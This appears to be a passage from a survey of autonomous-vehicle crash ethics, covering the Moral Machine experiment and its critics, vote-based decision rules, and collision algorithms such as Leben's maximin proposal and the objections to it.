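The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people more strongly than others did, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters had a similarly weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a similarly moderate preference for lawful pedestrians.

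These differences can change the order of the preferences. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that the Eastern cluster gave more weight to obeying the law than to youth. In the Southern cluster, high status counted almost as much as youth. Anyone who wants to build the strongest preferences into a car must therefore choose between the global ranking and the local one.

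The clusters match known cultural groups only roughly. As a check, the researchers divided the countries into nine clusters and compared them with the nine groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a standard chart of the world's cultures. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. That is clearly better than random grouping, but the clusters also put Vietnam with Britain and the United States, and Mongolia with France.

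The Moral Machine's public website can make countries look more different than they are, because it rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores as a cultural standard for robots. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means only that the preference was weaker there than in the other 116 countries, not that people were indifferent to the number of deaths. The underlying AMCEs for this preference run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so even where it was weakest, people spared the larger group in about 70% of cases.

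### Individualism, the rule of law and inequality

The researchers also compared countries' answers with facts about their societies, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Respondents in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives (0.50, across 87 countries) and for saving the young (0.43). Awad and colleagues link the second result to collectivist cultures' emphasis on respect for older people. The study's measure of individualism is rather narrow, since it rests largely on surveys of IBM employees.

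Respondents in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The correlation across 122 countries was 0.30, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law went with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in sparing the law-abiding.

Economic inequality had a correlation of 0.41 with the preference for sparing high-status characters across 98 countries. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who see inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences. They also suggest that wealthier people may have been over-represented among respondents, especially in unequal countries, in which case the correlation partly reflects who visited the website.

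### Who answered

Respondents found the website and chose to take part, and this self-selection is a problem for the whole experiment. Among those who filled in the survey, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The worldwide averages also give more weight to countries with many visitors.

Awad and colleagues reply that the data are probably reliable because they fit established cultural groups and correlate with national statistics. This shows that the answers are not just noise. However, young male graduates in Japan and Brazil could differ from each other in the same way as the two populations do, and still be a poor guide to what either country thinks.

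A better reply is the researchers' re-weighting of the United States data. They sorted American respondents into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each group by its share of the population in census data. Twenty groups had no respondents, but these made up less than 4% of the population. Re-weighting left the direction and order of the effects unchanged, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. That result bears most directly on occupants and bystanders, and it was the most sensitive to who answered. The method also assumes that people who play the Moral Machine think like others of the same age, gender, income and education. Nobody has repeated it for the other 129 countries.

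Their last reply is that the respondents resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars early. That would help a manufacturer predict sales, but the people crossing the road in front of those cars are a much wider group, with as much at stake as the buyers.

### Certain deaths and perfect recognition

In every case, the car can identify with certainty who is in front of it and predict with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Adding just three levels of probability for each group's death would have multiplied the number of cases by nine.

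The assumption is almost absurd for some features. A real car might distinguish a child from an adult, though not always. It cannot see that a pedestrian is an executive or a criminal, so it could not act on the preferences for sparing people of high status and not criminals unless somebody connected it to a database of personal records.

Uncertainty about outcomes could also change people's answers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey article, describes a study in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result. The Moral Machine could not have found this preference because its cars cannot brake. The closest option was to stay on course without braking, and the preference for doing so ranked last of the nine. Researchers have tackled the separate problem of how a car should act on probabilities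 with route planners that distribute risk.

### A choice without an equal option

The most serious objection is that users must choose between two pictures. A user who thinks that cars should ignore age can't say so, because either choice kills the younger group or the older one. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this forced choice had created some of the preferences.

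In their first study, 2,352 people from Britain and the United States answered questions about how to program self-driving cars. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. About half the participants had to choose between two options, for example killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Unlike the Moral Machine, the study asked about one feature at a time.

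The people with two options favoured the same groups as the Moral Machine's users, which is good evidence that the Moral Machine's results in these two countries do not come only from its unusual sample. But the third option changed the answers greatly. In the choice between women and men, 87.7% of those who had to choose saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the equality option chose it. Paulo and colleagues give figures from the study's supplementary tables that show large changes even for the strongest preferences. The share who would save children fell from 96.1% to 22.2%, and the share who would save the larger group fell from 99.6% to 60.0%.

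The first two options mentioned killing but the third did not, so some participants may have thought that treating people equally meant nobody died. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. The table shows how many people chose equal treatment under each wording.

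| Feature | Study 1: "treat equally" | Study 2: decide without considering it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number of lives | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The new wording reduced support for equality, but most people still wanted cars to ignore gender and age. Most also wanted cars to ignore fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), and 53.1% wanted to spare people who obeyed the law.

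In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Almost 90% preferred the car that ignored personal features.

Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean anybody wanted cars with that bias on the road.

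### The reply, and what each method measures

*Nature* printed a reply from the Moral Machine's designers alongside the criticism. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues accept that users could not state a preference for equality, but argue that users could still act on one. Every case involved at least two features, so a user who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide by another feature. If millions had done this, age would have been at the bottom of the ranking.

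That is true only if nearly everybody did it. The researchers would find an AMCE of 0.49 if every user leaned towards the young to the same degree, but also if 49% of users always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age completely. In the second case, age would still come third even though most users would want cars to ignore age.

Awad and colleagues have a stronger argument about wording. They note that for half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the first study and the second. An even harsher version, in which the car "indiscriminately" kills children and elderly people, might have reduced that support further. People may also choose equality because it sounds respectable.

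They then presented previously unpublished data. After a session, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature, and set how much it should matter. Placing the age slider in the middle meant treating young and old alike. More than 99% of the users who saw this page (585,531 people) moved at least one slider. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, younger people and lawful pedestrians. The middle was the most common position for swerving, fitness, gender, and passengers versus pedestrians. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status. Users had favoured high-status characters in the pictures, but on the sliders they wanted to treat everyone the same.

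The sliders are weaker evidence than they look, because the website started each one at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people did not want to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at users who had moved each slider. This reduces the concern, but someone who moved a slider halfway to the middle may still have been influenced by where it started.

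"Equality" is ambiguous too. Paulo and colleagues point out that it could mean ignoring people's traits and staying on course, or choosing at random. Choosing at random would kill the larger group about half the time, but hardly anybody in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted to save fewer people. So it is unclear what the 39.7% who wanted to treat large and small groups "equally" had in mind.

The two methods may measure different things, which would explain much of the disagreement. When gender was the only difference, 87.7% of people chose to save the women. In the Moral Machine, where other features also varied, the share was about 56%. Many people seem to use gender to break a tie when a researcher insists on an answer, without thinking that a car should take it into account. A forced choice records the tie-breaker but not whether the respondent would rather have had none, which matters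 more for programming a car.

Whether people want cars to favour the young remains unresolved. Most slider users favoured the young, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age under either wording. The evidence that people prefer to save more lives is much stronger. That preference held when people answered with sliders, and when the equality option mentioned killing, 81.6% still chose to save the larger group.

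### Can such answers guide policy?

Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers should at least know what the public thinks, but should not treat the data as the final word. They reasoned that people who reject the ethics of self-driving cars will not buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, which would make the ethicists' work useless. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the team suggests that officials might use public preferences to break a tie when experts disagree. Where officials overrule the public, as Germany's ethics commission did by forbidding distinctions based on age, they could use the data to anticipate the reaction.

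Some critics reject even this use of the data. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris accused the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about the vehicles and the nature of morality. He thought it outrageous that individuals' preferences might decide who lives and dies.

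Savulescu and colleagues agree with the critics that some preferences should have no influence, however many people share them. If the Moral Machine had asked about ethnicity, many users would probably have favoured their own group, and no government should program cars to follow that preference. Majorities have held terrible moral views before. But Savulescu and colleagues reject relying on moral theory alone, because no theory commands general agreement. In the classic trolley case, utilitarians would divert the trolley, some duty-based theorists would not, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. The theories also depend on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, and experiments show that wording affects philosophers' intuitions too.

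Their alternative is to weigh public attitudes alongside ethical principles and people's actual behaviour, and to look for a policy that fits all three. Public attitudes would count for more where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. This is a sensible way to handle the Moral Machine's results. It would exclude the preference for executives over homeless people, which conflicts with the principle of equal standing and which users dropped when they had the chance. It would give weight to the preference for saving more lives. The preference between passengers and pedestrians would count for little, because it was weak, depended on the sample and the choice of cases, and mostly disappeared on the sliders.

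Researchers have nevertheless used the data as a standard without this kind of filtering. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a voter with preferences taken from its Moral Machine answers, building on earlier attempts to turn the votes into decision rules. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their nine AMCEs are from the human ones, so a model scores worse if it ignores social status.

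## Turning collected judgements into one decision rule

The nine AMCEs summarise how people answered the Moral Machine's cases, but a programmer needs a rule that also works in cases nobody has judged. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built one from the same website's data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the right ethical principles, so the researchers propose letting the public vote instead. There is no time to hold a vote just before a crash, so their system predicts how each person would vote and combines the predictions in advance. They intend it only for cases that have no technical solution and that the law does not settle.

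### A vote among 1.3 million models

The data consist of 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each option with 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the characters of each type, one is the total, and the other two record whether the group is in the car or on the road and whether it is crossing legally.

They then build a model of each person, which consists of 23 weights, one for each number. Multiplying the weights by an option's numbers and adding up the results gives that person's score for the option. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the scores only set the odds:

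P(person prefers *x* to *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 84% and a difference of 2 into 98%. The researchers pick the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

Next they average the weights across all 1.3 million people. In an emergency, the car would use these averages to score each option and take the highest-scoring one.

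The researchers prove a theorem that connects this method to voting. Suppose the averaged model describes an electorate, so that a ranking with a 10% probability is held by 10% of voters. The option with the highest score then wins, or ties for first place, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Ordinary elections lack this guarantee, so the winner can depend on which of these rules is used.

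The theorem applies to the averaged model, but real voters may be split into camps that one set of average weights cannot represent. To see how much this matters, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count over the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. The researchers call this agreement "accuracy", but it measures only how well averaging reproduces a vote among the models. It does not measure whether the models match the people or whether the decisions are right.

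The individual models may be unreliable, because each estimates 23 weights from only 14 answers. The researchers ran a simulation with 20 artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 30 answers from each voter, the learned models picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had 10 weights, and 74.6% when each had 20. This check isn't possible for the Moral Machine's users, because their true weights are unknown.

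Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. Averaging will cancel random slips, but not the mistakes and prejudices that most people share. The method looks more promising in another project that some of the team worked on, which decides where 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, should send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work. Many compared up to 100 pairs, and their models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

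### Learning about one person from the rest of the group

A different remedy for the shortage of answers comes from Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They assume that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a shared average:

individual's weights ~ Normal(group's weights, Σ).

The matrix Σ records how widely members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. In a culture that greatly values infants, for example, people probably value pregnant women too, so an answer about one helps estimate the weight of the other. The model also breaks characters into shared features, so a choice to save a female doctor is evidence about the person's weights for women and for doctors.

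Kim and colleagues illustrated the method with 99 Danish respondents, estimating the group's weights and how each person departed from them. To test its predictions, they used data from 10,000 people who had finished a session, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. The predictions improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people, but those of a model that treated each person separately did not.

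The researchers also found that 1,727 American respondents took longer to answer when the model's predicted odds were close to 50–50, which suggests that the model had identified the choices they found hard. Kim and colleagues leave it to the voting system to turn the weights into a decision for a car.

### What an average can hide

Averages of this kind can indicate the opposite of what most respondents prefer. A simplified design with five respondents shows this. Each case has two groups, each young or old and large or small, with every group's age and size drawn independently at random. Two respondents always favour the young and consider size only when both groups are the same age. The other three decide by size and favour the old only when both groups are the same size. If the groups are identical, everybody tosses a coin.

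| | Two respondents | Three respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First to be spared | Young, large | Old, large |
| Second | Young, small | Young, large |
| Third | Old, large | Old, small |
| Last | Old, small | Young, small |
| Effect of making an old group young | Up two places | Down one place |
| AMCE for being young | +0.5 | −0.25 |

Rising one place means beating one more of the four possible opponents, so each place is worth 0.25. The average is (2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.25) / 5 = +0.05 in favour of the young. A car that followed this average would spare the young when two groups were the same size, although three of the five respondents want the opposite.

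Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), writing about elections in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even when every respondent is rational. In their example, three of five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but the AMCE for men is −1/15 because those three care more about party, while the other two care more about gender. Imai (2020) reproduces the example in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides.

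According to Imai, the two sides in the resulting dispute agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether it is useful that an AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength, much as a Borda count does. This is useful for forecasting a candidate's share of the vote, but it is harder to justify in a rule for cars. The three respondents' preference for the old in the example is weak only in the sense that they care more about numbers, and that is no reason to overrule them when the numbers are equal.

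The reversal does not seem to have happened for age in the Moral Machine. Its age cases put equal numbers on both sides, and when Bigman and Gray made people choose by age alone, nearly everyone saved the children. The 98.2% agreement in the voting system's test is less reassuring than it looks, because that vote also takes strength of preference into account. Suppose two people's scores favour the young by 2 and three people's favour the old by 0.5. The average score favours the young by 0.5. The young also win the vote among the models with 58%, because each of the three who favour the old still adds 0.31 of a vote for the young. Both methods therefore choose the young, although three of the five people favour the old.

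### Countries as voters, and vetoes for minorities

A majority can also impose a rule that a minority finds intolerable. To address this, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* proposes rules for deciding which options a society should consent to at all, rather than for choosing one winner. An option can be excluded if too few people approve of it, if it disproportionately harms a united minority, or if a decisively better option is available. One of the rules gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. For example, a tenth of the voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and agree that more than nine-tenths of the alternatives are better.

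The Moral Machine supplied one of five sets of test data. The researchers treated each of 137 countries as a single voter, with 24 weights fitted to the country's pooled answers. The countries voted on 100 driving policies, each a random set of 24 weights. In some simulated elections, a country approved of the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that scored best on its own weights. In others, it approved of any policy that agreed with it on most of the dilemmas it had strong views about.

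In these 60 elections, no policy that the veto rule would have blocked won majority approval, whereas at least one did in 37 of 60 elections about who should receive a donated kidney. But majority approval was still a loose requirement, allowing an average of 27 policies per election that at least one country rejected, even though every election had at least one policy that all countries approved. The veto rule alone was even looser, and in every election it allowed at least one policy that fewer than half the countries approved.

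The experiment compares voting rules well, which was its purpose. However, the unanimity does not show a worldwide consensus on crashes, and it is a poor guide to which policy the world's population would accept. Each voter was a whole country, and pooling a country's answers had already removed the disagreements among its people. That probably explains much of the difference from the kidney data, which came from 301 individuals. Small countries also counted as much as large ones.

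### From what people prefer to what a car should do

Even a perfect count of preferences would leave a gap in the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Most people prefer that a car in this situation does X.
2. A car should do whatever most people prefer.
3. Therefore, the car should do X.

Surveys can support the first premise, but they cannot establish the second, because it is a moral claim. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out how quickly researchers moved from one to the other. Awad said the Moral Machine's original purpose was purely descriptive, but he, Dsouza and Rahwan also helped write the proposal to automate decisions by vote. Noothigattu and colleagues make the move openly, saying their work began when they realised the data could serve both purposes.

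Harris thinks the second premise is plainly false. He compares the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Paulo and colleagues reply that although majorities can be wrong, it doesn't follow that they are likely to be. This is a fair defence of asking the public, but it does not support the premise, which requires the car to follow the majority even when the majority is wrong.

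Weaker premises are easier to defend. One is that a widely shared judgement is some evidence of what is right. Savulescu and colleagues accept this, especially when people from different cultures agree, but hold that the judgement stops counting as evidence if it turns out to come from prejudice. They also argue, on democratic grounds, that matching the public's preferences counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons may outweigh it. Paulo and colleagues add that a majority's preference may become law as long as it respects constitutional rights. They see a special danger when the majority votes on its own survival, as when a population that is 70% elderly decides whether cars should save the elderly or the young.

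A third possibility is that following the vote maximises utility, which is how Kim and colleagues describe the voting system. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises the attempt to give the system ethical authority on this basis. Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that it can make "credible" decisions, which need not be ethical. The word "utility" is also misleading, because these utilities are numbers inferred from clicks and measure which deaths respondents would choose, not anyone's welfare.

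All three weaker premises leave room to reject preferences that are prejudiced or unreflective, and there is evidence of both. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller trolley studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. Other studies suggest that people's mood can change their answers. The Moral Machine avoided the worst of this by not asking about ethnicity. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that this omission was itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are neither an accurate picture of a culture nor grounded in ethics. The omission did filter the public's preferences before anyone voted, which is a good reason to state the principle behind the filter, but not to remove it.

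Millar proposes letting users choose some of the settings, which would avoid a common rule. Savulescu and colleagues reject this because people would program their cars to save their own families or people like themselves, which could leave everybody worse off. Their middle position adapts Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together. They would do the same with the public's judgements.

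Some of this filtering would be simple in the voting system. To remove social status, a programmer could give executives and homeless people the same weight as any other adult. Age is harder, because the public's answers depend on how researchers ask the question, and ethical principles support different answers. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later account of the method, leaves open how to decide whether to revise the principle or the intuition when they conflict. Two panels could therefore start from the same forty million answers, follow the method conscientiously, and program cars to behave differently.

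Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a clearer order of priority for future versions of their system, in which ethical or legal principles would decide the cases they cover and the vote would decide the rest. A principle would therefore override the public where they disagree, but somebody would still have to choose the principles and write them in a form that a car can apply.

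## Collision algorithms derived from moral theories

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown, bases a collision algorithm on John Rawls's version of contractualism. A collision algorithm tells a car which option to take when it may not be able to avoid a crash. Rawls thought that people who did not know their own position would choose maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. Leben applies this rule, which Rawls used to judge the institutions of a society, to the choice between the people inside a car and the people in front of it.

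### How the algorithm works

The car first lists everyone whom the crash could harm and every action it could take. It then estimates each person's chance of survival under each action. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a detailed summary on a philosophy blog, breaks the rest of the procedure into three steps:

1. For each action, find the lowest chance of survival that it leaves anybody.
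2. Choose the action for which this lowest chance is highest.
3. If two actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next-lowest chances. If every value ties, choose at random.

In the blog's example, four pedestrians stumble into the road. Braking leaves each of them a 0.05 chance of survival, and swerving into a wall leaves the passenger a 0.01 chance. Anyone who escapes the collision has a 0.99 chance. The car brakes because 0.05 is better than 0.01, although braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to only 1.03. If the 0.05 and 0.01 are swapped, the car swerves.

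Leben (2019) develops the proposal in the book *Ethics for Robots* and explains where the numbers might come from. The car would use records of past crashes to estimate the risk to each person from the speed and angle of the impact and the person's protection, size and age. It could use default values for anything it cannot detect. Leben would not let it consider occupation, race or religion, and he calls the Moral Machine misguided and dangerous for its questions about social traits. He thinks a car could in principle consider how many years of healthy life each person has left, but he expects this would outrage the public.

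The book also corrects the third step, in which the car originally set aside every value equal to the tied one. Suppose one action leaves three people with chances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and another leaves them with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The original rule removes every 0.5, then every 0.9, and then tosses a coin, although the second action makes one person much worse off and helps nobody. The corrected rule, called leximin, removes only one tied value from each side at a time, so it compares 0.9 with 0.5 in the second round and selects the first action.

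In the classic trolley case, where either one person or five will certainly die, the original rule decides by coin toss, while the corrected rule, leximin, saves the five.

### One crash under several rules

Suppose three pedestrians are in the path of a car with one occupant. If the car goes straight, each pedestrian has a 0.6 chance of survival and the occupant has a 0.99 chance. If it swerves, the pedestrians are certain to survive, but the occupant's chance falls to 0.5.

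Going straight leads to 3 × 0.4 + 0.01 = 1.21 expected deaths, and swerving leads to 0.5, so a utilitarian who counts only deaths would have the car swerve. Leben's car follows maximin and chooses the option with the higher minimum chance of survival. That minimum is 0.6 for going straight and 0.5 for swerving, so the car goes straight. It would do the same if there were 300 pedestrians with a 0.6 chance of survival each, even though going straight would kill about 120 of them on average. But if the occupant had a 0.61 chance of surviving a swerve, the car would swerve even for a single pedestrian. Crash records are unlikely to provide estimates accurate enough to justify such a sharp switch.

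Programmers can interpret a duty not to redirect harm in at least two ways. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) compares an algorithm that chooses the least severe injuries with one that it labels "deontological" and associates with Kant. The second algorithm never changes the car's planned course, so in this crash the car goes straight. The label is generous, because the algorithm can keep the car on course without considering any duty.

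*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* proposes a subtler constraint, that the car should minimise harm but give special protection to people not involved in the impending crash. The article bases this protection on the difference between a right not to be harmed and a right to be helped, which resembles Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to aid them. An occupant of the crashing car is presumably already involved, so the constraint would allow the car to swerve and put the occupant at risk. If swerving instead endangered somebody on the pavement, with the same 0.5 chance of survival, the car would have to go straight on. Utilitarians and Leben would treat that person the same as the occupant.

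Under a rule that gives priority to the occupant, the car compares 0.99 with 0.5 and goes straight on. Leben quotes Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, who said in 2016 that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". The *Daily Mail* reported that the company's cars would run over a child rather than risk injuring their passengers. Leben calls the headline an overreaction but thinks the opposite answer would have produced an equally bad headline.

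### Making the people who created the danger bear it

None of these rules takes account of how the pedestrians came to be in the road. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), Kauppinen argues that this can matter more than the number of people at risk. In one of his cases, three students racing home jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer towards him, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness created the danger.

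He claims that the students are liable, not that they deserve to die. Being liable means that they have lost their right not to be harmed in this way. A person is liable if she could have known that her action might create such a danger, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily. In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners into traffic. The runners had good reason to believe the road was closed, so they are not liable, and the driver should save the three by steering towards the one.

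More controversially, Kauppinen argues that even a careful user of a well-maintained self-driving car is liable to a small degree. In his example, a freak fault sends the car towards a woman sunbathing in a park, and it can miss her only by driving its user into a ravine. His argument has four main steps:

1. The user chose an activity that she knew, or should have known, might endanger others.
2. The sunbather did nothing of the kind, so only the user is liable.
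3. A third party who can direct a danger towards either of two people should direct it towards the one who is liable.
4. The programmer is such a third party, and should therefore make the car direct more of the risk towards its user.

Kauppinen suggests that, because the user's liability is small, the user and the sunbather might share the risk through a lottery, for example with a 4/5 chance that the car endangers the user and a 1/5 chance that it endangers the sunbather.

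For the crash with three pedestrians, this means survival chances alone do not determine what the car should do. If the pedestrians were crossing carefully, the car should probably swerve. If they had run into the road for fun, it should go straight on. With the same lottery, the expected deaths would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.642, slightly more than if the car always swerved.

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that users are responsible in this way, because a user whose car crashes did the same as other users and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free her from blame, but that it is still fairer for her to bear the harm from her own choice than for a stranger to. This is a good reply for an adult who went out for a drive. It does not cover a child in the back seat, who chose nothing, or a user who had no other way to get a heart attack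 victim to hospital, and Kauppinen himself would excuse that user.

A car would therefore have to determine why its occupants are travelling and whether the people in front of it are reckless, misled or running from an attacker. Kauppinen accepts that cars will not be able to do this in the near future. He considers a compromise in which human drivers have to take over where a collision with people is likely. He expects that this would cause more accidents overall but spare some innocent people. The extra accidents are a serious drawback, even if harm is distributed more fairly, and a driver with a second to react may not judge recklessness well either.

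### Leben's argument and Keeling's objections

The worked crash shows that maximin can accept more than twice as many expected deaths as the alternative. Leben therefore needs a strong argument for it. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A fair rule for crashes is one that self-interested people would agree to if they did not know which of the people in the crash they were.
2. These people would care about primary goods, which everyone needs whatever their aims in life. In a crash, each person's chance of survival measures the relevant good.
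3. They would choose maximin.
4. Therefore, the car should choose the option that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival.

Leben defends the first premise by arguing that morality developed to help self-interested creatures cooperate, so the best moral theory is the one that most reliably produces cooperation. People who do not know who they are have no reason to exploit anybody, and Leben argues that maximin leads to cooperation in standard games where utilitarianism or libertarianism sometimes fails to. But a cooperation game has an outcome that leaves every player better off than if they all acted selfishly. The worked crash has no such outcome, because whatever helps the pedestrians harms the occupant. Maximin's success in the games is therefore weak evidence that it is right for the crash.

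Geoff Keeling criticises the next two premises in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He points out that survival is a primary good but that a chance of survival may not be one. People who choose between Leben's options are choosing between chances of survival.

If chances of survival are what matter, Leben's car should not always go straight on in the worked crash. Swerving with a probability of 0.44 would give all four people a chance of survival of just over 0.77, whereas the worst-off people get 0.6 when the car always goes straight. Yet Leben allows a random choice only when the options tie. If survival itself is what matters, choosing at random is no improvement, but then it is unclear why the algorithm should compare chances at all.

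The third premise is the most disputed. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people in the crash would have about a 30% chance of dying (1.21 / 4) if the car went straight on and a 12.5% chance (0.5 / 4) if it swerved, so a self-interested person would want it to swerve. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to argue that people in Rawls's original position would maximise the total benefit rather than the minimum.

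Keeling draws on the Archimedean property, an assumption of standard decision theory. If you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer a gamble between A and C to B if C is unlikely enough. Most people accept such gambles when they cross a road to buy a better lunch. Somebody who follows maximin never does, because the worst possible result is still C. In the worked crash, with 300 pedestrians, the chance of being the occupant is only 1 in 301, yet under maximin the occupant's slightly worse prospects still outweigh the great improvement for everyone else.

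Leben's book replies to Harsanyi in a way that would also answer this objection. Leben agrees that people should maximise their expected benefit when they know the probabilities. But, like Rawls, he supposes that they do not know how many people will end up in each position. They would know that somebody has a 0.5 chance of survival, but that might be one person or five million, so they cannot calculate their own risk and should choose cautiously. Leben defends withholding these numbers with the example of a society in which one person in fifty is disabled. People who knew that figure could gamble on not being the one, and would not treat the disabled person's interests as their own.

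That worry is reasonable for a permanent minority but less convincing for crashes, because most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, and the car can detect how many people are in front of it. Leben's own tie-breaking rule, leximin, is another problem. It has to count people, because it saves five over one when all of them face the same loss. The people choosing the rule must therefore not know the numbers when they adopt maximin, but know them when they break ties. Leben concedes that Rawls would probably have preferred the original tie-breaking rule, but adopts leximin mainly because it never picks an option when another would benefit someone without harming anyone.

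Critics also object that the algorithm treats careful people unfairly. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, the algorithm steers it towards the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. A utilitarian algorithm would do the same. Leben dismisses the fear that riders would stop wearing helmets, since a helmet is far more likely to save a rider in an ordinary crash than to cause a car to hit her in a dilemma. He answers the charge of unfairness by saying that the program does not aim to hit anyone, and that a rule people would choose without knowing their position is fair by definition. The first answer makes no difference to the rider who is hit, and the second works only if the third premise is true.

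One objection to maximin is that it lets more people die. Philosophical Disquisitions reports Leben's answer that every moral rule gives counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. This may well be true, but it is no reason to prefer maximin to a rule that saves more lives.

### A setting for each user or one for everybody

Since philosophers disagree about which rule a car should follow, some writers have suggested letting the user choose. *The Ethical Knob* (2017), by the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, describes a dial inside the car. At one end the car favours its passengers, at the other it favours other people, and in the middle it gives every life the same weight. The manufacturer would provide the dial and make sure the car followed the setting, but the user would make the moral choice, as human drivers do now. In the worked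 crash, the car would go straight on if the user had turned the dial fully towards herself, and swerve if she had set it to the middle.

Kauppinen would let users set this dial to sacrifice themselves, but not to kill an innocent person so that they survive. A human driver might be excused for failing to steer into a ravine, since morality rarely demands that people accept almost certain death. But someone who chooses a setting in advance accepts only a tiny chance of dying in a rare crash, which is much less to ask. This argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on his more controversial claim that every user is liable.

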